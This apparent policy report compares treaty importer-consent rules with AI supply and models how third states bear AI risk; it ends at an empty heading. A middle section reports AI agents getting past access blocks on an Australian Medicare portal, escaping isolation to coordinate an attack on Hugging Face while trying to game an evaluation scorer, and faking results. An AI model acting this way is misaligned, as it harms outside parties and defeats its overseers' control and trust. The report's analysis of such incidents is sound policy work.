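# Importer consent and AI risks borne by third states

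## How importer consent works in the Basel, Rotterdam and Cartagena treaties

Under the importer consent rule in international environmental law, a hazardous good may enter a state only if its government has agreed in advance and with adequate information. The rule suits hazards that stay in the importing country. If a contractor buries imported solvent waste outside the port, a leak will foul the soil and wells nearby, in the country whose government let the waste in. But if the same government buys the use of an AI system that is very good at finding software flaws, someone there could use it to attack hospital networks. The hospitals that lose their records may be on another continent, in countries whose governments nobody consulted.

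Three treaties apply the rule. The Basel Convention of 1989 covers hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living organisms with engineered genes, known as living modified organisms. Under Basel and Rotterdam, the procedure is called prior informed consent. Cartagena's version, which applies to organisms meant for release into the environment, is called advance informed agreement. In this report, "importer consent" means the importing state's agreement under any of these procedures, or under a similar one that states might adopt for AI.

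The exporting state is the state whose territory or jurisdiction the good or AI system comes from, and the importing state, or recipient, is the state that receives it. A transit state is a state whose territory a shipment crosses on its way to the importer. A third state is any state other than the exporter and importer that a given transfer may harm, including a transit state if the passing cargo puts it at risk.

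AI supply means giving a foreign recipient the use of an AI system, and it takes two forms. With hosted access, the supplier keeps the model on servers it controls and the recipient sends requests over a network, so the supplier can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or end the service. The supplier can instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The recipient can then copy the model and run it on its own machines, and the supplier can no longer switch it off.

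### Basel: consent to a shipment

InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025) is the treaty text on a United Nations portal for environmental agreements, with the amendments in force on 1 January 2025. The thing that crosses the border is waste. It may belong to the treaty's own hazardous categories, or the law of the exporting, importing or transit party may treat it as hazardous. There is also a class of "other wastes", which includes household rubbish and some plastic and electronic scrap. A shipment goes through these steps:

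1. Under Article 6(1), the exporting state notifies the importing and transit states in writing, or makes the exporter or the producer of the waste do so. The notice must contain the 21 items in Annex V A. Among them are the reason for the export, the composition and hazard class of the waste, the process that generated it, the quantity, the route, the insurance, the disposal method and the actual disposal site.
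2. Under Article 6(2), the importing state replies in writing. It may consent, consent with conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
3. Under Article 6(3), the exporting state holds the shipment back until it has written confirmation that the importing state has consented and that the exporter and the disposer have a contract specifying environmentally sound management. Article 2(8) defines that phrase as taking all practicable steps to protect human health and the environment from the waste.
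4. Under Article 6(9), each person who takes charge of the waste signs a movement document, and the disposer reports back on receipt and again when disposal is complete.

*Controlling transboundary movements of hazardous wastes*, a guide from the Basel Convention's secretariat, calls this procedure the heart of the control system. By default, each shipment needs its own consent. Articles 6(6) to 6(8) allow a general consent for up to twelve months where the same kind of waste goes regularly to the same disposer through the same customs offices. A state can also ban imports outright instead of reviewing each case, and Article 4(1)(b) then obliges the other parties to stop their exporters from shipping the waste there.

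Article 4(1)(c) of the Basel Convention forbids the export of waste unless the importing state consents in writing, and no deadline turns silence into consent. If consent was obtained by fraud, Article 9(1)(c) classes the shipment as illegal traffic. Where the exporter or generator is at fault, the exporting state must have the waste taken back or, if that is impracticable, properly disposed of. Even when consent is valid, Article 8 requires the exporting state to ensure that the exporter takes the waste back if the parties to the contract cannot complete the disposal as agreed and nobody finds a sound alternative within 90 days. These take-back duties work because waste can be shipped back, whereas a recipient that returns a file of model weights may still have a copy.

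### Rotterdam: a standing answer for each chemical

The Rotterdam procedure starts with a chemical rather than a shipment. The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2014) contains the articles, along with the annexes as they stood in 2013. The Rotterdam Convention's *Text of the Convention* lists later changes only to the annexes.

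The parties must list a chemical in Annex III before importing states are asked whether they consent to its import. Under Article 5, a party that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home must notify the secretariat within ninety days. Once two such notifications from different world regions meet the information requirements, a committee of government-designated experts reviews them and may recommend listing. Under Article 6(1), a developing country can also propose a pesticide formulation that is causing problems under the conditions of use in its own territory. The conference of all the parties makes the final decision, which requires consensus under Article 22(5)(b).

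After a chemical is listed, the secretariat sends every party a decision guidance document, which sets out the chemical's properties, hazards and uses and the bans or problems that led to the listing. Article 10(2) gives each party nine months to respond. It can accept future imports, refuse them, accept them on conditions, or send an interim response while it decides. The secretariat circulates the responses every six months, and exporting states then have up to six months to make their own exporters comply. In the latest round, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III*, two pesticide entries took effect on 22 October 2025, and the parties had until 21 July 2026 to send their import responses. A state's refusal of carbosulfan applies to all future shipments for the listed uses until the state changes its response.

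Under Article 10(9) of the Rotterdam Convention, a state that refuses imports of a listed chemical must refuse them from every source and must also ban its production for domestic use. This keeps governments from using the procedure to protect their own manufacturers, and it ties the decision to what the state is willing to expose its own people to.

A party's silence is a much weaker barrier under Rotterdam than under Basel. Under Article 11(2), exporting states must hold back a chemical if the importing party fails to respond, but this bar begins only six months after the secretariat first reports the missing response, and it expires after one year. It doesn't apply if the importing state has registered the chemical, if there is evidence that the chemical was previously used in or imported into that state and no ban followed, or if the exporter requests and receives explicit consent. Chasek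 (2023), in *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, describes a stricter rule that flatly prohibits exports to any party that has not given explicit consent. The difference matters because some parties don't respond. In November 2022 the treaty's compliance committee requested a letter to parties that had yet to send any import response, according to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Exports and imports of chemicals listed in Annex III* (2024).

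When a state exports a chemical that it has banned or severely restricted at home but that is not on the list, Article 12 requires it to notify the importing state but not to wait for permission. It must give notice before the first export and then once each calendar year. If the importing state doesn't acknowledge the first notice within thirty days, the exporting state must send another and make reasonable efforts to see that it arrives.

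The consensus rule for listing strongly affects which states are asked for consent. The expert committee recommended listing chrysotile (white) asbestos in 2006. As Chasek recounts, it has come before every conference since without agreement, and the objectors in 2022 included Kazakhstan, Russia, India, Pakistan and Zimbabwe, all of which still use it. The only additions in the 2025 text are carbosulfan and fenthion. Any country may still ban chrysotile under its own law, and nearly 70 have. But an importing state cannot get the treaty's guidance document or enforcement by exporting states, because other states have blocked the listing. A right to informed consent therefore depends on an earlier collective decision about which hazards need it, made partly by states with a stake in the trade.

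### Cartagena: a decision on a first release

The Centre for International Law's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), an unofficial copy of the treaty, defines a living modified organism as one with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Advance informed agreement applies to a small part of the trade in such organisms. Under Article 7(1), it applies before the first intentional movement of an organism for deliberate release into the importing state's environment. This would include a new type of modified maize seed for planting, but not modified soybeans shipped to an oil mill, because Article 11 covers organisms meant for food, feed or processing. Under that article, a state that approves such an organism for domestic use posts its decision to a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and other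 states decide on imports under their own law. Article 6 also exempts organisms in transit or bound for sealed facilities such as laboratories.

For a first release, the exporting state notifies the importing state in writing or requires the exporter to ensure notification. Under Annex I, the notice must include at least the organism's identity, the genetic change and the technique used to make it, the habitats where the organism might persist, the intended use, the quantity and an existing risk assessment. It must also state whether the exporting state has banned the organism and why, and the outcome of any notifications to other states. The importing state has ninety days to acknowledge receipt.

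Cartagena then requires a risk assessment, which neither Basel nor Rotterdam requires of the importing state in this form. Under Article 15, the importing state must ensure that the assessment is carried out in a scientifically sound way, but it may require the exporter to do the work and the notifier to pay for it. Under Annex III, the assessors identify the new traits that could do harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, combine these into an overall estimate of risk, and recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. Within 270 days of receiving the notification, not counting time spent waiting for further data, the importing state must approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the period. It may restrict the import even where the science is unsettled, under Article 10(6), and may later change its decision in response to new evidence,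 under Article 12(1).

Under Article 10(4) of the Cartagena Protocol, the importing state must give reasons for its decision unless it consents unconditionally. This exception is harmless if a bad approval would affect only the importing state, but a neighbour that might also suffer would want to know the reasons for the approval.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing state's silence does not count as consent, whether it fails to acknowledge a notification (Article 9(4)) or to communicate a decision (Article 10(5)). A shipment can go ahead without specific written consent only if the importing state has allowed this in advance. The state can tell the notifier that the shipment may proceed after at least ninety days without further written consent (Article 10(2)(b)), or it can exempt whole kinds of import, provided that adequate safety measures apply (Article 13).

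### Why the importing state decides

The treaties respond to a grievance that hazardous goods were arriving in countries whose governments did not know what they were getting or could not judge it. Toxics Link (2023) notes that concern about the dumping of hazardous chemicals long predated treaties regulating the trade, and one early response was an international register of toxic chemicals to help importing countries make informed decisions. Chasek traces the Rotterdam procedure to the rapid growth of chemical production and trade in the 1960s and 1970s. Many developing countries had no officials who could assess the products and no rules or infrastructure for managing them. In 1989 the UN's food and environment bodies added a voluntary consent procedure to their existing codes, and nine years later states turned it into a binding treaty. Basel's preamble reflects the same concern, referring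 to the limited capabilities of developing countries and to every state's sovereign right to ban foreign waste.

Telling the importing government and letting it refuse is a good remedy for that grievance. It assumes that the state that decides is also the state mainly exposed to the risk. When that is true, the same country receives the fee for taking the waste and suffers the damage if the landfill leaks, so its government has a reason to weigh the two with some care. That government probably also knows things the exporting state doesn't, such as how deep the groundwater is or whether farm workers own gloves. And the people harmed by a bad bargain at least live under the government that made it, even if the official who signed it lives far from the landfill.

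The wording of the Cartagena and Rotterdam treaties reflects an assumption that the risks of an import fall on the importing state. Cartagena's Article 10(6) concerns adverse effects "in the Party of import", and Article 16(2) requires states to impose measures based on the risk assessment to the extent necessary to prevent harm within the importing state's territory. Rotterdam's rule on domestic production treats an import decision as part of a state's policy towards its own population.

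The treaties assume that the importing state bears most of the risk. This is usually roughly true for a landfill or a sprayed field, although waste leaches into rivers that cross borders, pesticides wash downstream and pollen travels. The assumption fails in one case under Basel. Article 2(11) defines the importing state to include a state where waste is merely loaded before disposal in an area outside every state's jurisdiction, and the treaty's list of disposal operations includes release into the sea and incineration at sea. The drafters needed a state to consent to such shipments and chose the one where the waste is loaded, even though the pollution mainly affects other places. Separate treaties on dumping at sea restrict these forms of disposal.

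### What other states get

Among third states, those on the shipment's route have the most protection, but only under Basel. Article 6(4) gives a transit state that is a party to the treaty 60 days to consent, set conditions, refuse or ask questions, and the shipment may not start without its written consent. According to a summary by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, all the states concerned must consent in writing before a movement may proceed. A transit party may waive the requirement for its written consent, in general or for certain shipments, and those shipments may then proceed if it does not respond within 60 days. A transit state outside the treaty must be notified but has no veto, since Article 7 extends only the notification rule to it. Rotterdam excludes mere transit from its definitions of import and export, though Article 14(5) lets a party report that it needs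 information on listed chemicals crossing its territory. Cartagena leaves transit to each state's own law.

Basel's transit veto is the only provision in the three treaties that lets a state other than the importer stop a transfer because of risk to itself. Only states on the waste's route have this veto. A nearby state downstream of the landfill does not, even if it is much more exposed than a country the waste only passes through.

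Basel also restricts the exporting state even when the importer has consented. In InforMEA's text, Article 4(2)(e) forbids a party to allow an export if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be managed in an environmentally sound manner, and Article 4(2)(g) requires the importing state to keep such waste out. A government therefore cannot lawfully agree to take waste that it expects will be burned in an open pit. Under Article 4(9), parties may allow a movement only if the exporting state lacks the means to dispose of the waste properly itself, the importing state needs the waste as raw material for recycling, or the movement meets another criterion that the parties have set.

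Article 4(10) of the Basel Convention goes furthest in separating consent from responsibility. The state that generated the waste must require its sound management, and it may not "under any circumstances" transfer that obligation to the importing or transit states. An exporting government therefore cannot use the importer's consent as a defence under this article.

These duties help third states indirectly. The definition of sound management covers human health and the environment beyond the importing state's border, so an exporter that applied it properly would have to consider harm to a shared river and everyone along it. But the exporting state makes that judgement, relying largely on information from the exporter and the disposer. A third state that disagrees can, if it is a party, report a suspected breach to the secretariat under Article 19 or start a dispute under Article 20, but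 neither step suspends the shipment. The dispute goes to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal only if both sides accept that, either in the particular case or by a declaration in advance.

Basel prohibits waste movements regardless of consent in two situations. Article 4(6) bars exports for disposal south of 60° South latitude, which includes Antarctica, whether or not the waste crosses a border on the way. No government can consent for that region, so the drafters did not need to decide whose consent would count. Article 4A, the Ban Amendment, has been in force since 5 December 2019 among the parties that have accepted it. It bars members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the European Community and Liechtenstein from sending hazardous waste to any other state, for dumping or for recycling. A poorer state cannot import such waste from them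 even if it wants to. The ban protects would-be importers, partly from their own governments, but does little specifically for their neighbours. It does not cover shipments between two rich states or between two poor ones, even if the disposal site drains into a third state's lake.

The remaining protections concern information, most of which arrives late. Under Basel's Article 13(1), parties that learn of an accident during transport or disposal must ensure that other states at risk hear of it immediately. Under Article 13(4), a party that thinks a planned movement may affect its environment can ask for copies of the notification and the reply to be sent to the secretariat. This could reveal a dangerous plan before the ship sails, but it does not give that party the power to stop the movement.

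Cartagena has the fullest duty of this kind. If the importing state has approved a modified organism and a release there threatens to carry it over a border, with significant harm likely to biodiversity in other states, Article 17 of the Centre for International Law's text obliges the government to notify the affected or potentially affected states as soon as it knows. It should tell them how much has escaped, what traits the organism has, how the release happened and what might contain the damage, and it must consult them immediately so that they can take emergency measures. The duty extends to states outside the treaty, because Article 3(k) widens the definition of a transboundary movement for this purpose. Article 16(3) also requires each party to take measures to prevent such escapes, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before a first release. Neighbouring states still have no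 say in whether the organism comes into the region, which is a serious omission for organisms engineered to spread.

Rotterdam gives third states almost no protection. If farmers in one country spray a listed pesticide that their government has agreed to import, and the runoff reaches the next country, the consent procedure does not let the downstream government object beforehand, and no article requires that it be warned afterwards, as Cartagena does. The downstream government would have to rely on general duties to prevent cross-border harm.

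Basel's Article 4(11), Rotterdam's Article 15(4) and Cartagena's Article 2(4) also let a party adopt stricter protections than the treaty requires, as long as they are consistent with the treaty and the party's other legal obligations. An exporting government worried about a third state can therefore write export rules that block a transfer the importing state has already approved. None of the consent procedures requires that government to ask the third state first, or to refuse the transfer on that state's behalf.

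## How an AI system supplied to one state can endanger others

Suppose a government buys an AI system to decide who gets disability benefits, and the system wrongly turns down thousands of claims. The people who lose money live in that country and can take the benefits office to its courts. Much the same goes, with weaker remedies, for a system that the police use to follow dissidents around the capital. Importer consent fits these domestic harms about as well as it fits a landfill. The importing state knows its own welfare rules and its own police, it can run a trial before it signs, and it has to live with the result. (A government may happily accept surveillance that its people would refuse, but Basel has that problem with landfills too.)

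A cyberattack launched from the importing state harms the other states whose hospitals or ministries lose their systems. These states are easy to identify after an attack but much harder to identify before the AI system is supplied, whereas a map shows who lives downstream of a waste site. Other harms would reach everyone. Someone might use an AI system to help engineer a pandemic, or people might lose control of a capable system and be unable to correct it or shut it down. The importing state's population would be among the victims, but its government can consent only on behalf of that population.

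A single AI system may be capable of all of this. A notice under the Basel Convention names the disposal site, and one under the Cartagena Protocol names the organism's intended use. But a general-purpose model that a government buys to process benefit claims may also be able to write attack code, so a government that agrees to the supply for domestic reasons also accepts the model's other capabilities. It could avoid some of them by accepting only hosted access that the supplier has restricted to one task. If it held the weights on its own machines, it would have to trust that nobody removed the restriction.

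An AI system supplied to one state can endanger others if people in that state misuse it, if someone steals it or passes it on, or if it acts beyond its instructions.

### Misuse by people in the importing state

An importing state can act against misuse by making it a crime to hack with the system, limiting who gets an account, requiring operators to keep logs, and prosecuting offenders. If the supplier hosts the system, it can also monitor the traffic. But no government can know its users' intentions in advance, and it doesn't run the foreign networks they might attack. These measures also give other countries little protection if the government itself misuses the system, for instance through an intelligence service that wanted it for espionage.

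The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the cyber capabilities such a user would have. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test of a model made by the US developer Anthropic. AISI built a simulated company network and set the model a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

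The simulated company had no active defenders or common defensive tools, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access to them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a harder test, which used a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from the US developer OpenAI, broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*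 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This result has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff looking for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned against reading the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The tests make it likely that a user with little skill who had the model without its safeguards could do real damage to the many organisations that are worse defended than a well-run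 bank, but they don't show that anyone with such a model could bring down a bank of that kind.

Rapid changes in AI systems make it difficult to apply a rule that relies on information given in advance. In a later round of tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A chemical on Rotterdam's list has the same properties when the shipment arrives as it did when the guidance document arrived. But a government that agrees to hosted access in April may be getting a different system under the same name by summer, and the assessment behind its consent would no longer describe what its users can do.

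Attackers already use AI tools against governments. The European Commission has confirmed that an attack it detected on 22 October 2026 involved a publicly available AI tool (Martin 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. At the end of November, the Canadian government said that AI-powered attacks had probably hit its networks too. Daily Sabah's *Canada says govt networks likely hit by AI-powered cyberattacks* lists a portal for import and export permits among the targets. The Commission has not named its attackers, and unless it is known where they operated from, nobody can say which government, if any, could have stopped them.

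### Theft and onward transfer

A government that holds a model's weights can lose control of them. Foreign spies might copy them from its servers, an official might sell them, or the government might hand them to an ally. Beforehand, the importing state can guard the machines, vet the staff and forbid re-export. Afterwards it can do almost nothing, because the new holder can run the copy anywhere. It may not even notice the loss, since the original still works.

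Hosted access carries less of this risk, since there are no weights in the importing state to steal. Outsiders can still gain access through a shared password, a resold account or a front company. The supplier can close such an account once it finds it, but the importing state often can't see any of the account's traffic. Suspected onward access was an issue in the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, which the next section describes.

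ARTEX, the AI tool that Politico linked to the attack on the Commission, illustrates how little withdrawing a tool achieves once copies exist. It connects to large language models and automates parts of a network attack. According to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*, its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and criminals soon adopted it. The developer then closed the source code and stopped issuing new versions. Copies, translations and rebranded versions kept circulating, and researchers at the security firm Censys found about 1,500 instances on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) reports, citing an FBI notice, that various attackers had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August.

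ARTEX is an imperfect stand-in for a stolen model, because its developer published the code and because the most capable models need far more computing power to run than a hacking tool does. A thief without that power could do little with stolen weights, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the computing power.

A consent rule for AI could treat onward transfer as a new export, which would need its own notice and the next recipient's agreement. An honest importing state would comply, but a thief or a government passing the model on in secret would not.

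### A system acting beyond its instructions

Misuse and theft require someone who means to do wrong, but an AI agent (a system that pursues a task through a series of actions on computers) can cause harm that nobody intends. After agents attacked the US company Hugging Face, Kristen Moore of Australia's national science agency said in Scimex (2026) that nobody had instructed the models to attack an outside organisation, but they worked out that doing so could help them reach their goal.

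That attack and the breach of an Australian government portal are the most closely examined cases of 2026. Both arose in OpenAI's own work with its own models. They are relevant to importer consent because they show that an agent's work can affect people far from those running it. Neither is evidence that a consent rule failed, because no state had imported anything.

In *Press conference* (24 September 2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that on 18 June, OpenAI's researchers had used an internal model to gather information online about public spending on medicines. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent got around the blocks and opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It also wrote files to an internal server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the agent lacked the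 usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The damage seems to have been slight. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, rated the impact as low, and OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had read patients' records. The slow warning is more worrying. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but told Australia only on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A state that doesn't know it has been harmed can't complain to the exporting or importing state.

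The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was far larger. It began in July during cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI acknowledges that several models in them were operating under reduced safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from another group, Redwood Research, to OpenAI's premises for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and many were looking for a way to pass tasks that an oversight had made impossible. Agents recognised in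 their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined it anyway.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. Their data omit a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, though METR says that the redactions it doesn't flag removed nothing important to its conclusions. These limitations make METR's figures less certain but cast little doubt on its main finding, that isolation failed on a large scale. But Hugging Face is a US firm, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes, so the case shows harm to an outsider but doesn't clearly show harm across a border.

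One case, at the UK government's AISI, is closer to importer consent. According to OpenAI, the institute was testing the US company's models with internet access deliberately enabled and cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task, and reports that the institute has since tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring. A foreign government body that understood the models better than most recipients would had agreed to use them, but its agreement did not protect the people the agents acted against.

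It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, but that count includes agents that only faked their results, which harms nobody abroad. Some effects that cross borders are trivial. For example, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German software wiki that hardly anyone had edited in ten years.

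An importing state can reduce the danger by limiting what agents can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, advises individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve their actions (ASD 2026). An importing government could require the same of its own departments, but work would be slower, and an agent that waits for approval at every step saves much less of it. The government also can't inspect or correct the training that produced the behaviour, because the developer did that training, usually in the exporting state. And if the limits fail, the government can't secure a portal on another continent.

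### How large the risk is

AI systems already act on other people's computers without authorisation, so the dispute over cyberattacks is mostly about how well they would do against alert defenders. The dispute over pandemics and loss of control is about whether the danger is real.

Sceptics call these catastrophic risks speculative, and the record so far gives them considerable support. The agent in the Medicare portal read spending statistics. The attack on the Commission held up its payroll system and medical claims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and their activity wound down after many of their runs ended. To cause mass death, a system would have to be much more capable or have a much more harmful aim, and it would have to get past people who by then had strong reasons to stop it. Each of those steps is possible, but nobody has observed the whole sequence,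 and estimates of its probability rest on judgement.

The best experimental evidence on the sceptical side comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifier refusals cannot explain the outcome.

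Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models did seem to help a little. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the group with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

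This result matters because the same kinds of model outperform experts on written biology tests. Anyone who infers from those scores that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a virologist has to explain why that didn't happen in this trial. The result is weaker evidence about an AI system that a government might import in late 2026. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models are more than a year old. Progress in hacking since then doesn't prove similar progress in helping with laboratory work, which depends heavily on manual skill and equipment, but it is a reason not to treat the 2025 figures as an upper limit. The participants also weren't the people other states would most fear. An importing state's trained biologists, or its weapons programme if it has one, would start from a very different level of skill.

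Loss of control is even harder to test, because a trial that produced it would itself be the disaster. Researchers can only look for parts of it. The Hugging Face case included some of these, such as agents evading isolation and coordinating at scale, but not others. Most importantly, there was no sign that the agents could keep running against the wishes of the machines' owners.

If the sceptics are right that catastrophic scenarios are far-fetched, the case for giving other states a say over AI supply rests mainly on cyberattacks, which are damaging but usually recoverable; if they are wrong, the case is much stronger. A government that consents to a powerful system because it agrees with the sceptics decides the question for everyone the system could harm, even if its reasoning is honest and careful. The Cartagena Protocol lets an importing state refuse a genetically modified organism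 while the science is unsettled. An AI rule copied from it would give no such power to a third state that found the same evidence more worrying than the importer did.

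## Why an importing state may agree when others stand to lose

A government can judge the dangers of an AI system correctly, care about its own people, and still agree to an import that does more harm than good. This can happen when its own country gets the benefits and other countries would suffer most of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality, an effect of a decision on parties who had no part in making it.

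### The importing state's calculation

Let B be the importing state's benefit from the AI system, after paying for it. Let L be the expected harm the transfer adds worldwide, meaning the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Let s be the importing state's share of that harm. A government that considers only its own country will agree when B is greater than s × L. If nobody else benefits, the transfer is worthwhile overall only when B is greater than L. When B is between s × L and L, the government will therefore agree to a transfer whose expected harm is greater than its benefit.

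Suppose that supplying a system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm, L, is then $1 billion. An importing state that would bear 2 per cent of the loss counts $20 million of expected harm. If the system is worth $200 million to it, the state gains $180 million on balance and agrees. Other countries bear $980 million of expected harm and get nothing, so the world is $800 million worse off.

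For a landfill that leaks mostly into the importing state's own soil, s might be 95 per cent. With the same L, the government would count $950 million of harm and turn down the $200 million. It would accept a deal that left the world worse off only if the benefit fell between $950 million and $1 billion.

The gap also affects how much risk a government will tolerate. For the world as a whole, a $200 million benefit justifies at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster. The importing state in the example would accept any chance below 1 in 1,000, a limit 50 times as high.

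Importing states can also lose from such agreements. Suppose 50 states, each bearing 2 per cent of any disaster, get the same offer, and each transfer adds the same risk. Each government gains $180 million by agreeing, whatever the others do. But if all 50 agree, each also bears $20 million of expected harm from each of the other 49 transfers, and ends up $800 million worse off than if none had agreed. All 50 would do better under a rule binding them all to refuse.

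Real governments don't calculate quite like this. A government that cares about foreigners, or expects retaliation or demands for compensation, will count more than its own share of the harm. One that wants the system for attacks on a rival may count the rival's losses as a benefit. Putting everything in dollars also obscures the deaths that a disaster on this scale would cause and the fact that a net gain for the world can leave some countries much worse off.

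The result depends most on L, which nobody has measured for an AI system. If the chance of disaster were 1 in a million, L would be only $10 million, and the importing state would be right to agree even though it ignored 98 per cent of the harm. For cyberattacks, the losses are smaller but much more likely, and the importing state's share of the harm may be close to zero if attackers aim only at foreign networks.

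### Why the exporting state may agree too

An importing state can't complete the transfer alone. The exporting state may be able to block it, and a large exporting state has much more to lose from a worldwide disaster. Suppose that it would bear 25 per cent of the harm and that the sale brings its supplier a profit of $150 million. The positions are then as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | Benefit | Expected harm | Net |
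|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Importing state | 200 | 20 | +180 |
| Exporting state | 150 | 250 | −100 |
| Third states | 0 | 730 | −730 |
| World | 350 | 1,000 | −650 |

At this price the exporting state should refuse, because it counts $250 million of harm against $150 million of profit. But the importing state has a net gain of $180 million. If it pays the exporting state an extra $140 million, each state has a net gain of $40 million. Together they count $270 million of harm against $350 million of benefit, so the deal can still go through, even though it leaves the world $650 million worse off.

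The exporting state's involvement helps by raising the benefit needed for a transfer to go ahead. The importing state alone would agree to any transfer that benefited it by more than $20 million, whereas the two states together need a combined benefit of more than $270 million. Many transfers that make the world worse off can still go ahead, because third states bear 73 per cent of the harm and take no part in the bargain.

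The example also treats the exporting state as a single party, although the seller is usually a company. A company that collects the $150 million and expects to pay for little of the damage would sell at the original price. Its government could stop the sale only if it knew about it, had the legal power to block it, and wanted to use that power against one of its own firms.

### Benefits to third states

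Third states can also gain from a transfer. A country that uses an AI system to find and repair flaws in widely used software makes everyone who runs that software safer, including people in countries that never had access to the system. If G is the benefit to third states, the transfer is worthwhile overall when the benefits to the importing and exporting states plus G exceed L.

An importing state that ignores G may refuse a transfer that would help the world. Suppose L is still $1 billion, but running the system would take so many scarce engineers that the importing state expects a benefit of only $10 million. It counts $20 million of harm, so it refuses. If the repairs would have been worth $1.5 billion to third states, the refusal costs the world $510 million, before counting the exporting state's profit.

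Counting G can also change the conclusion of the first example. The $200 million transfer made the world $800 million worse off only because nobody else gained from it. If others had gained more than $800 million, the importing state's consent would have made the world better off, even though the state didn't consider those gains. A low value of s is therefore a reason to distrust a government's consent, but it doesn't prove that the consent was a mistake. Compensation or a collective decision could in principle correct both mistaken consent and mistaken refusal.

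### When well-meaning governments misjudge the risk

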